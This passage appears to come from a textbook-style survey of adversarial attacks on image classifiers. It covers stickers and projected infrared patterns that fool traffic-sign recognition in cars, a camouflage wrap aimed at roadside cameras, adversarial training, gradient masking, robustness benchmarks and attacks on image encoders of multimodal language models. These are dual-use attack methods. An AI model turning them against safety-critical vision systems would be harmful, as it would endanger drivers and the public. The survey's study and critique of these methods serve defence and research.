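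The position of the stickers affected how well they fooled the classifier. To choose where to put them, Eykholt and colleagues first ran the attack over the whole sign, with a penalty that favours a few strong changes, and looked at where those changes clustered. They then ran it again with a mask that confined the changes to those regions. They shaped some masks like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs and tend to ignore.

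The third term is the loss for the target label, averaged over many pictures of the sign. Expectation over transformation (EOT) also averages over views, but the 3D-printed turtle was designed using simulated ones. Eykholt and colleagues argued that a simulation can miss physical effects, so $X^V$ includes real photographs of signs from different distances and angles and in different light, along with digitally cropped, brightened and distorted versions. The function $T_i$ shifts and tilts the perturbation to match the sign in photograph $i$. Their argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare attacks made with and without real photographs.

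The middle term is the non-printability score, which Sharif and colleagues had devised for printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition:

$$\mathrm{NPS}(\delta) = \sum_{\hat p \in R(\delta)} \; \prod_{p' \in P} \lvert \hat p - p' \rvert$$

Here $R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the perturbation and $P$ is the set of colours the printer can produce. For each colour in the perturbation, the formula multiplies together the distances from that colour to every printable colour, so the product is zero if the printer can produce the colour exactly. If a printer can produce only three greys, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the 0 to 1 scale, then a grey of 0.5 adds nothing to the score. A grey of 0.7 adds 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024, and pure white adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045.

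### Fifteen photographs and a drive

The main target, LISA-CNN, had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The researchers trained it on only the 17 most common of the 47 types of US road sign in the LISA dataset, because many types had few examples. It classified 91% of its test images correctly. A second network, GTSRB-CNN, was trained on German signs, with the German stop signs replaced by US ones, and had a test accuracy of 95.7%.

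For the laboratory test, the researchers photographed each sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away. They counted an attack as successful only if the network correctly classified a clean sign from the same position and gave the altered sign the target label. For the road test, they fixed a phone to a car and started filming about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign. They drove towards it at up to 20 miles per hour (32 km/h) and classified every tenth frame.

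| Alteration | Classifier | Laboratory photographs given the target label | Road-test frames given the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Graffiti stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 | not reported |
| Faded arrow on a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | 11 of 15 | not reported |
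| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

The 100% success rate for the stickers was therefore measured on 15 photographs, and some of the successes were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN assigned a probability of 0.37 to "Speed Limit 45" and 0.31 to "Stop". From straight ahead at 10 feet or more, the wrong label always had a probability of at least 0.67.

The network classified all the clean signs correctly, which rules out distance and angle as the cause. But Eykholt and colleagues report no test with ordinary stickers of the same size in the same places. Random stickers would be unlikely to produce the researchers' chosen label as consistently as these did, but this evidence is weaker with only 17 labels than it would be on ImageNet. With so few labels and no "none of these" option, the network may tend to give damaged stop signs the same wrong label.

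The attack also worked beyond small sign classifiers. When the researchers put a sticker on a microwave oven, Inception v3, which has 1,000 ImageNet categories, labelled the oven a phone in 9 of 10 photographs.

### From frames to a car

All of these networks were classifiers, and the researchers cropped every picture of a sign by hand before classifying it. A car has to find the sign first, usually with an object detector. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped the pictures at random, requiring only that most of the sign be visible, the abstract stickers produced the target label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. They produced a wrong label of any kind in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. The researchers did not test detectors in this paper, but they report that an improved version of RP2 later fooled the detector YOLO.

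A car also sees a sign many times as it approaches, so the effect of an 84.8% success rate depends on how the car combines those views. If it takes a majority vote over the frames, as the researchers expected, the attack easily succeeds. If it stops whenever it has clearly seen a stop sign once, the remaining 15.2% of frames may be enough to defeat the attack.

They also had white-box access, whereas a real attacker would usually have to attempt a transfer from another network.

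### Speed-limit signs on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman International tried to fool the sign-recognition system in a real car. They chose speed-limit signs because most commercial systems at the time recognized no other kind. They knew nothing about the car's software, so they designed the signs to fool their own classifiers, which distinguished eight speed limits. They also restricted the perturbations to shades of grey so that the signs would look worn or sun-damaged.

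The researchers expected fewer than 5% of the signs to transfer to the car, so they screened the designs before printing any. They displayed about 1,500 on a television, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres and at angles of up to 45 degrees, and classified the photographs with a different network. About 100 designs fooled that network in more than 90% of the views where it had recognized the clean sign. The researchers picked some of these by hand, printed them at full size and put them up around a test track in the Negev desert.

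The researchers drove the car past the signs for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h and read the sign-recognition system's output from the car's internal data network. Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the system, and those signs had the same effect on almost every lap.

The 40% applies only to signs that had already passed a difficult screening test. If 40% of the roughly 100 designs that passed would have worked on the track, and none of the rest would have, the rate among all the original designs would be below 3%. Screening is realistic for an attacker who can choose which signs to print, but because of it the 40% doesn't measure how vulnerable the car is to a typical adversarial sign.

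The figure also depends on the scoring. Some signs made the system freeze for about a minute, which Morgulis and colleagues counted as a successful attack although they could not determine the cause. They counted no reaction to a sign as a failed attack, because they considered ignoring an adversarial sign a sensible response. But an attacker who wants to hide a speed limit from the car would succeed if the system ignored the sign.

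### Four cars on a parking roof

Finding out whether such attacks work on cars in general requires testing more than one. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested four borrowed or rented cars of model year 2023 or 2024, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed-limit signs, and one recognized both, which made five functions to attack.

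They tested hiding attacks, which are meant to stop a system from detecting a sign. They chose the three published methods that had already transferred between models in physical tests: the detector version of RP2, "Seeing isn't Believing" (SIB) and "Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles" (FTE). They made each attack against two object detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Three methods, two detectors and five functions gave 30 combinations. They drove past each altered sign three times on the roof of a car park.

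The attacks failed on every run in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked on all three runs in the other two. Both successes, one with RP2 and one with SIB, were against stop-sign recognition in the car that recognized both kinds of sign. The same car recognized every altered speed-limit sign. FTE, whose inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial car, failed on all four cars.

The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models. None of the three methods had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them. Poor rebuilding probably doesn't explain the difference, because on the detectors the original papers had attacked, the rebuilt versions of RP2 and FTE did about as well as the originals, and SIB did considerably better.

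Three runs are too few to establish a success rate for any one combination. At the 95% confidence level, the true success rate could be as low as about 37% after three successes in three runs, and as high as about 63% after three failures. The failures are more convincing together, because they total 84 runs without a success.

The researchers tested one model from each of four brands. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this estimate is too generous because it counts all the sales of five brands.

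### When the car remembers the sign

During the tests, Wang and colleagues noticed that the cars did not simply display what the camera saw at each moment. To investigate, they parked each car, held an unaltered sign in front of it for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign on every run. If it was a speed limit sign, for example, the limit appeared on the display as the car passed the spot.

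They call this spatial memorisation. The system stores a sign's type and position until the car has passed that position, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections of one object from frame to frame, typically drops an object within three seconds of losing it.

An attack that hides a sign from such a system has to work throughout the approach, because one clear view is enough for the car to store the sign. Faking a sign is easier, because the false detection has to last only long enough for the system to store it. An attack that always fails in the first half of the approach and always succeeds in the second would therefore always fake a sign but never hide one, although its average success per frame is 50% in both cases.

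Wang and colleagues turned this into two new measures. They divide the distance $d$ over which the system can normally detect the sign into $n$ segments, and $f_i$ is the attack's success rate per frame in segment $i$. The car travels at speed $v$ and needs to see a sign for a time $t$ to memorise it. The success rates for hiding and faking are then

$$\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)} \qquad \mathrm{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

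The approach contains $m = d/(vt)$ stretches, each just long enough for the system to memorise a sign. If the success rate is $f$ everywhere, the formulas reduce to $f^m$ for hiding and $1-(1-f)^m$ for faking. With five stretches and a rate of 50% per frame, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and faking about 97%. The stickers had a success rate of 84.8% against LISA-CNN in the road test. At that rate, an attack that had to work in all five stretches would succeed 44% of the time.

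The stickers were meant to change the label, however, and whether they succeed depends on what the car does when it reads the same sign differently as it approaches. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work at a distance, but if a later reading replaces the first, an attack on a speed-limit sign has to work at close range. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule the cars follow.

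They recalculated the hiding attacks with printed stop signs, measuring outdoors at up to 30 metres. All the targets were object detectors. The figures in the table are averages over several driving speeds and memorisation times.

| Hiding attack | Per frame, detector it was made for | SysHA, same detector | Per frame, six other detectors | SysHA, six other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
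| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 had a higher average per-frame success rate on the detector it was made for than on the others, but a lower SysHA. It hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and failing in that one range would be enough for the system to detect the sign.

The new measures can also change which attack ranks higher. SIB has a hiding version and a faking version. On the detector they were made for, the hiding version was about three times as successful per frame, but with memorisation taken into account, the faking version was more successful, at 87.6% against 45.1%.

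The formulas treat the stretches as independent, so they probably underestimate the chance that hiding succeeds. A perturbation that works at 20 metres is likely to work at 18 as well, so the chance of an unbroken run of successes is higher than the product. For faking, the same dependence makes the formula overestimate the chance of success.

Memorisation also can't explain all the failures on the parking roof. One of the two cars with a stop-sign function did not memorise signs, yet all six attacks on it failed. Both successful attacks were against a car that did memorise them. Some attacks must have failed simply because they did not transfer between models, and Wang and colleagues claim only that memorisation may be one major factor.

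The low test speed probably also made hiding the sign harder. For safety, the cars drove at 5 miles per hour, so they took more than 20 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with less than four seconds at 30 miles per hour. If an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames and memorisation takes one second, the formula gives a success rate of about 10% at 5 miles per hour and about two thirds at 30. Some of the attacks that failed on the roof might therefore do better in traffic.

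### Pictures that a detector reads as signs

If faking a sign is easier than hiding one, attacks that fake signs should work better on real cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that they do. Its method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures that look like street art or logos to people but that an object detector identifies as traffic signs.

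The researchers tested DiffSign on the sign-recognition systems of two leading car brands. The cars drove past each picture ten times while an experimenter in the back seat watched whether the false sign appeared on the display. One of the cars could not recognize stop signs, so the pictures imitated a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. To prevent memorised signs from affecting the results, the researchers moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear before each run. The overall success rate was 97%.

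This agrees with the prediction from spatial memorisation, but the test does not isolate the effect of the goal, because the attack also differed from those on the parking roof. DiffSign also transfers unusually well. In a simulation with 1,000 random placements, it fooled eight detectors at an average rate of 82.7%, compared with 17.0% for the faking version of SIB.

The cars displayed false signs but did not brake for them. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a driving simulator, where the car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs. It never stopped for the older attacks, largely because it detected them too late to react.

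It is less clear whether people see something other than a sign. Of 121 participants, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary stop sign. Only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, so people might still notice it.

A second experiment gives some idea of what the detector responds to. The researchers generated fake stop signs that lacked one feature of a real one, and tested whether 100 people and the detector would identify each as a stop sign.

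| Feature removed | People who saw a stop sign | Pictures in which the detector found one |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 35% | 62% |
| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Text | 19% | 82% |
| Pattern | 37% | 71% |
| All four | 16% | 54% |

People were least likely to recognise the sign when the word "STOP" was removed, but this change affected the detector least, because it relied more on shape and colour. The detector also found a stop sign in more than half the pictures that had none of the four features, so it must have been using something else as well. But the experiment can't isolate how the detector normally recognises stop signs, because the researchers had optimised the pictures to fool a detector and generated only three for each condition.

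### Edges, wear and infrared light

Other recent attacks aim to make changes to a real sign less noticeable. Papers on these attacks often make claims about road safety, although their tests may involve no car. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) altered only a thin band along the sign's edge, on average less than 10% of the picture. They attacked four classifiers trained on 58 classes of sign. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and cropped the photographs.

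The prints fooled their target network 78.3% of the time and the other three networks between 43.3% and 51.7% of the time. All four networks had classified the clean prints correctly. The most distant photographs were taken at 1.5 metres, where a sign as wide as an A4 sheet looks as large as a 76-centimetre stop sign does from between 5 and 6 metres. At that distance a car has almost reached the sign, and the success rate was already falling as distance increased. Ji and colleagues used image-similarity scores to measure how inconspicuous the band was and left a study with human observers for later.

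In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) disguise the perturbation as rust, cracks, dirt or peeling paint. They train a generative network on pictures of clean and damaged signs, then search the kinds of damage it can produce for one that misleads a classifier. The resulting pictures fooled classifiers both as files and in physical tests. Training a classifier on these pictures also made it better at recognizing signs with real damage.

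*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, NDSS 2026) describes an attack that projects a pattern of infrared light onto a sign and leaves no trace. People can't see the pattern, but many camera sensors register it, mainly as a shift in red. Earlier infrared attacks could only make a model misclassify a sign, while this one can also make it output a label the attacker chooses. The researchers tested it on systems that find a sign with a detector and then classify it, and on detectors that do both at once. They report success rates of up to 100%, including from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h.

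"Up to" refers to the best conditions, so it is a poor guide to the average. The attack also requires a camera without an infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues argue that many cars have such cameras, because filters cost money and make it harder to see in the dark. They informed Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla of their findings, but this is not evidence that the attack works on those companies' cars. Their program for detecting the infrared patterns reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of up to 99%.

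### A patterned Toyota

In August 2026, attention turned from traffic signs to the roadside cameras that record passing vehicles. The cybersecurity researcher Bill Swearingen had designed patterns for clothing and car wraps "to confuse Flock cameras", according to the headline of TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). Flock runs a network of these cameras.

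Press accounts differ in how much they claim. The headline of Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) states that the cameras could not tell the Toyota was a car. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) more cautiously describes patterns that can hinder "some surveillance algorithms". Neither statement is a measurement. Supporting the stronger one would require driving the same car past the same Flock cameras many times, with and without the wrap, and comparing how often the network recorded it.

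Most of the sign attacks that worked on academic detectors failed on commercial cars, so a test on some other detector would not settle the question. A drop in the detector's confidence would also be insufficient evidence, because a detector still reports any object whose confidence stays above a set threshold.

The wrap also has to hide the car, which is the harder of the two tasks. If a camera takes ten frames of a passing car and needs to detect it in only one, a pattern that works in 90% of frames would hide the car about 35% of the time, assuming the frames are independent. Even then, a system that looks for number plates directly could record the plate.

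## Networks that passed the one-step test and failed stronger ones

Researchers also use attacks to measure a network's robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly when every image is attacked. The result depends on the attack as much as on the network. Early tests often used FGSM, which takes a single step, and some networks that withstood it had almost no resistance to attacks that took ten steps.

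### Training on the attack

Szegedy and colleagues had already trained networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, but only FGSM made this cheap enough for extensive experiments. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used it to train networks on the mixed loss

$$\tilde L(\theta, x, y) = \alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

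with α = 0.5, so that clean and altered images counted equally. The program recomputes the perturbations from the current weights at every step. A fixed set of adversarial images would only teach the network about weaknesses it used to have.

For logistic regression, where FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly, the loss on the attacked image is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-ys + \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1}\right)$$

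Here $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Training can reduce this loss by increasing the margin $ys$ or by shrinking the weights. In a deep network, FGSM only estimates the worst perturbation, and the estimate can be poor.

On MNIST, adversarial training cut a maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, with ε = 0.25 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale. It also cut a larger network's error on unaltered digits from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% over five runs.

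Two control networks were trained with random noise of the same size instead of adversarial perturbations. One had noise of exactly +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and its error under FGSM was 86.2%. The other had noise spread evenly between those limits, and its error was 90.4%. The effects of random noise mostly cancel, so their training rarely included a difficult image. Adversarial training therefore lowered FGSM error because of the direction of its perturbations, not their size.

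The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the FGSM images made against the original network and 17.9% of those made against itself. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. The gap is small, but on 10,000 test digits it is larger than chance would explain. In hindsight, it looks like a warning that the trained network's own gradient no longer led to its worst weaknesses.

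### Reading the label from the perturbation

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied adversarial training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). Their networks resisted one-step attacks but not iterative ones. Some classified FGSM images more accurately than the clean originals, which should be impossible if the perturbation only removes or disguises evidence.

This effect is called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the loss, so the perturbation depends on that label. Because the single step is simple and predictable, a network trained on many such perturbations can learn which patterns go with which class and use the perturbation as a clue to the answer.

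When FGSM attacks a linear classifier of 3s and 7s, it adds one pattern to every 3 and its negative to every 7, so the added pattern is enough to reveal the label. A more flexible network trained on those images could ignore the digits and classify the images by the pattern. It would score very well under the same attack but could fail if an attacker used a different pattern.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio recommended computing one-step perturbations without the true label, for example by using the network's least likely class. This removes the clue to the correct label, but it doesn't make the one-step attack any stronger.

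### A loss curve that defeats one step

Suppose a classifier has two labels and an attacker can move an image along only one line, by up to 8 grey levels in either direction. The classifier is wrong wherever the loss exceeds 0.69, because the probability of the true label is then below one half. The loss is 0.2 at the original image. In the positive direction, it rises to 2.0 at +3, then falls to 0.1 at +8.

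FGSM computes that the loss rises to the right and moves the full distance to +8, where the classifier is more confident in the correct answer than it was at the start. An iterative attack that moves one grey level at a time succeeds at +3. Both attacks use the same correct slope, but the loss rises only over the first three grey levels.

An attack that takes small steps can also fail. On a different curve, the loss might rise slightly to the left, reach 0.3 at −1 and decline after that. To the right, it might dip until +2, climb to 2.0 at +6 and fall a little by +8. An iterative attack that starts at the original image goes to −1 and stays there. If it starts at a random point instead, it succeeds when that point lies between +2 and +8, which is 6 of the 16 available grey levels. With five random starts, the attack would find the peak at +6 about 90% of the time.

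These are examples of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples remain but the gradient no longer leads to them. The gradient can also vanish. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 doesn't change which label it chooses, so the same images still fool it. But if the scores for three classes go from 4, 2 and 1 to 400, 200 and 100, the probability of the second class falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers most programs use. The computed gradient is then zero, so FGSM has no direction in which to change the image.

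Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues argued in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that one-step training encourages masking. The training loss falls if the network becomes resistant or if its gradient produces weak perturbations, and the second may be easier to learn. They exposed the problem by taking a small random step before FGSM and by transferring examples from other networks.

Defences other than adversarial training had the same problem. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

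### Small steps from a random start

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the basic iterative attack started from a random point within the budget. A number after the name, as in PGD-10, gives the number of steps. Aleksander Mądry and four colleagues made PGD the standard attack for both testing and training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They wrote adversarial training as a problem with two levels:

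$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner problem is to find the worst perturbation of each image, and the outer problem is to find the weights that perform best against those perturbations. PGD solves the inner problem only approximately.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) follows a typical training recipe for CIFAR-10, which uses ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Ten such steps can move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other, so the attack can recover from a bad starting point. But they also make each training update take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Many researchers have therefore tried to make one-step training work after all.

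### The collapse of one-step training

One-step training often works for many epochs (passes through the training images) and then suddenly fails, which is called catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded it in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, while the network remained robust to FGSM. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs.

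To see what happened within that epoch, Pan trained the network again and saved its weights at short intervals. The main fall took only 75 batches. In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions (1 if parallel, 0 if perpendicular) fell from 0.82 to 0.00. FGSM had stopped producing difficult images, so the network was in effect training on clean ones.

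A short iterative attack did not reveal the collapse. Accuracy against PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, although ten steps defeated the network. A tester who replaced FGSM with three-step PGD would have concluded that the network had improved.

Pan also explains why training does not restore the lost robustness. When the weights moved in a straight line from a robust average to the collapsed network, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy, but the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, so minimizing the loss barely pushes the weights back.

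A random start does not reliably prevent this. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), FGSM training collapsed both with and without a random start, while ten-step PGD training and N-FGSM, another one-step method that adds noise, did not collapse. Pan checks accuracy under PGD-10 after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if it drops. Combined with a modified training loss, this prevented collapse in every run and gave 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Resetting the weights did not fix plain FGSM training.

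### Why a failed attack proves little

The true robust accuracy at a given perturbation budget is the share of images for which no permitted perturbation causes an error. An attack tries only some of these perturbations. Every error it finds is real, but it may miss others, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Adding a stronger attack can only lower that bound or leave it unchanged.

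AutoAttack, the usual standard since 2020, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

- Untargeted Auto-PGD raises the cross-entropy loss and adjusts its own step size.
- Targeted Auto-PGD aims for particular wrong labels with a different loss.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square changes square regions at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses the network's scores but no gradients.

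The different loss is a defence against vanishing gradients. In its untargeted form it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the true class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 4, 2 and 1, with the first class correct, it equals −2/3. For 400, 200 and 100 it is also −2/3, so multiplying the scores no longer hides the way to an error.

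*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) shows how misleading a single attack can be. It reports separate results for four attacks on a face-recognition network with MID, a defence meant to protect the privacy of its training data. The network classified 95.0% of clean images correctly. At ε = 0.031, its accuracy was 88.8% under Square, 16.9% under FAB and 0.9% under each of the two versions of Auto-PGD. Under all four together, it was 0%, because each attack succeeded on images that another had missed.

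The gap is smaller for networks that really are robust, but it can still change their ranking. The table's figures for ResNet-101 and Swin-L come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), and those for XCiT-L12 from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022).

| ImageNet network | PGD steps | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
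|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 100 | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| Swin-L | 100 | 63.9% | 62.3% |
| XCiT-L12 | 10 | 52.2% | 43.8% |

XCiT-L12 did slightly better under PGD-10 than a smaller version, but its final robust accuracy was disappointing. Retraining it with a two-step attack raised its final robust accuracy to 47.6%, higher than the smaller version's.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many properties of image classifiers, used FGSM and PGD rather than AutoAttack, because AutoAttack pushed nearly all ordinarily trained models below 10% accuracy, which left little difference between their scores. It also cites criticism that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. These objections don't make a high score under a weaker attack any better as evidence of robustness.

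### Attacks made for one defence, and guarantees against all

A fixed set of attacks can fail against a defence that the attacks' designers did not anticipate. Attackers design an adaptive attack around how a particular defence works. If the defence alters each image at random, for instance, the attacker can average the gradient over many random alterations, just as expectation over transformation averages it over camera views.

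In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) had to design such an attack against his own defence. The defence classifies an image by its distance from typical examples of each class, which it builds partly from the network's provisional labels. A tiny change to the image can switch a provisional label, so the output jumps and its gradient is unreliable. Wang therefore made adversarial images against several smoother substitutes, including the original classifier, and tested the defence on them. This is more informative than running AutoAttack on the defence directly, but it still gives only an upper bound on robustness.

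The public leaderboard RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. It aims to report the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated for each model. Its rules exclude some kinds of defence that mainly obstruct gradients.

A certified bound works from the other side. It is a proof that no perturbation within a given limit changes the label, so the share of images that are correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain such a proof. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least $p$, above one half, the label cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

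$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale and $p$ = 0.99, the radius is about 0.58.

That guarantee covers only small changes. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, a distance of 0.58 lets each value change by only about 2.7 grey levels out of 255. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the limit is about 0.4. The network may well resist larger changes, but the proof doesn't establish that.

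### The best scores

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the AutoAttack results of 186 robust models on RobustBench. The highest result in each category came from a network modified with MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features.

| Images | Budget (0 to 1 scale) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
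| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest of these models dates from 2024. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports 78.21% accuracy for the CIFAR-10 network under PGD-50, so AutoAttack lowered the estimate by about 3 points. An adaptive attack might lower it further, so the figures, which are the best AutoAttack scores in Bunzel's survey, do not prove robustness.

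Wu, Song and colleagues came close with a different design. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, they trained a transformer on the real CIFAR-10 training set plus 50 million generated images. It reached 74.97% robust accuracy, with a higher clean accuracy of 95.76%.

Making a network robust still lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The best ordinary classifiers in Bunzel's comparison reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, while the most robust networks are 5.9 and 12.2 points behind. Part of this gap comes from differences in design. Robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

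More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap in robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. They attribute the limit partly to the test, because at a perturbation limit of 8/255 some attacked pictures no longer look like their original class to people. Those pictures are not adversarial examples, so a network should not have to give them the original label.

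### Encoders that feed a language model

Many systems that answer questions about pictures use an image encoder to turn a picture into a list of numbers for a language model. The encoder often comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. An attacker can perturb the picture to change the system's answer, so researchers have tried adversarial training on encoders too.

*Double Visual Defense* (2025) found that short adversarial tuning on ImageNet at the end of training made CLIP much worse on clean images, and instead trained a version adversarially from the start. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that such tuning made the encoder far less sensitive to small pixel changes but also less expressive. The effect depends on the task, however. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), adversarially trained encoders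 were clearly better than ordinary ones at judging which of two pictures is more similar to a third.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, connected several robust encoders to a language model. The best encoders had been adversarially trained on large collections of captioned pictures. Under strong attacks, they raised accuracy on questions about pictures by an average of 11.7 points over earlier robust encoders that had to stay close to the original CLIP. Adversarially training the whole system added another 4.3 points if the encoder was already robust, but made the system worse on both clean and attacked pictures if the encoder was an ordinary one.

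They also found that randomly transforming each picture before encoding it made an ordinary system perform about as well under attack as the robust ones. In that test, the attacker had the model's weights but did not know about the transformations. An attacker who knew about them could optimise the perturbation over them, so this result is much weaker evidence of robustness than the gains from adversarial training.

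### Stickers lie outside the budget

A high score at 8/255 means that a network was accurate in a test that could change any pixel by up to 8 grey levels. A sticker leaves most of the picture unchanged but can change the pixels it covers by up to 255 levels. Brown and colleagues warned in 2017 that defences against small perturbations might therefore fail against patches.

In a linear score with weights of equal size, the average change per value determines how far the score can move. A patch on a mid-grey picture can change each value it covers by about 127 grey levels. If it covers 5% of the picture, the average change over the whole image is about 6.4 levels, so it can move the score further than a perturbation within the ImageNet budget of 4. In a deep network, resistance to changes of 4 levels is also weak evidence of resistance to changes of 127, because the loss may be flat near the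 original image and steep farther away.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, trained networks against PGD and then simulated two physical attacks on them: spectacle frames that fool face recognition and stickers on stop signs. The frames covered 6.5% of each picture. Under strong attacks, the best adversarially trained face network was right less than 40% of the time, and its accuracy on clean faces had already fallen below 70%. The best sign network's accuracy stayed below 50% on 40 stop signs, and most versions were hardly better than the undefended one.

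Randomised smoothing did better on the signs, at slightly over 60%, but worse on the faces, at under 20%. The defended networks were much more robust to the small pixel changes they had trained on, but this training had not prepared them well for the attacks on signs and faces. When Wu and colleagues trained networks on images containing a small adversarial rectangle, the networks became highly robust to the simulated frames and stickers.

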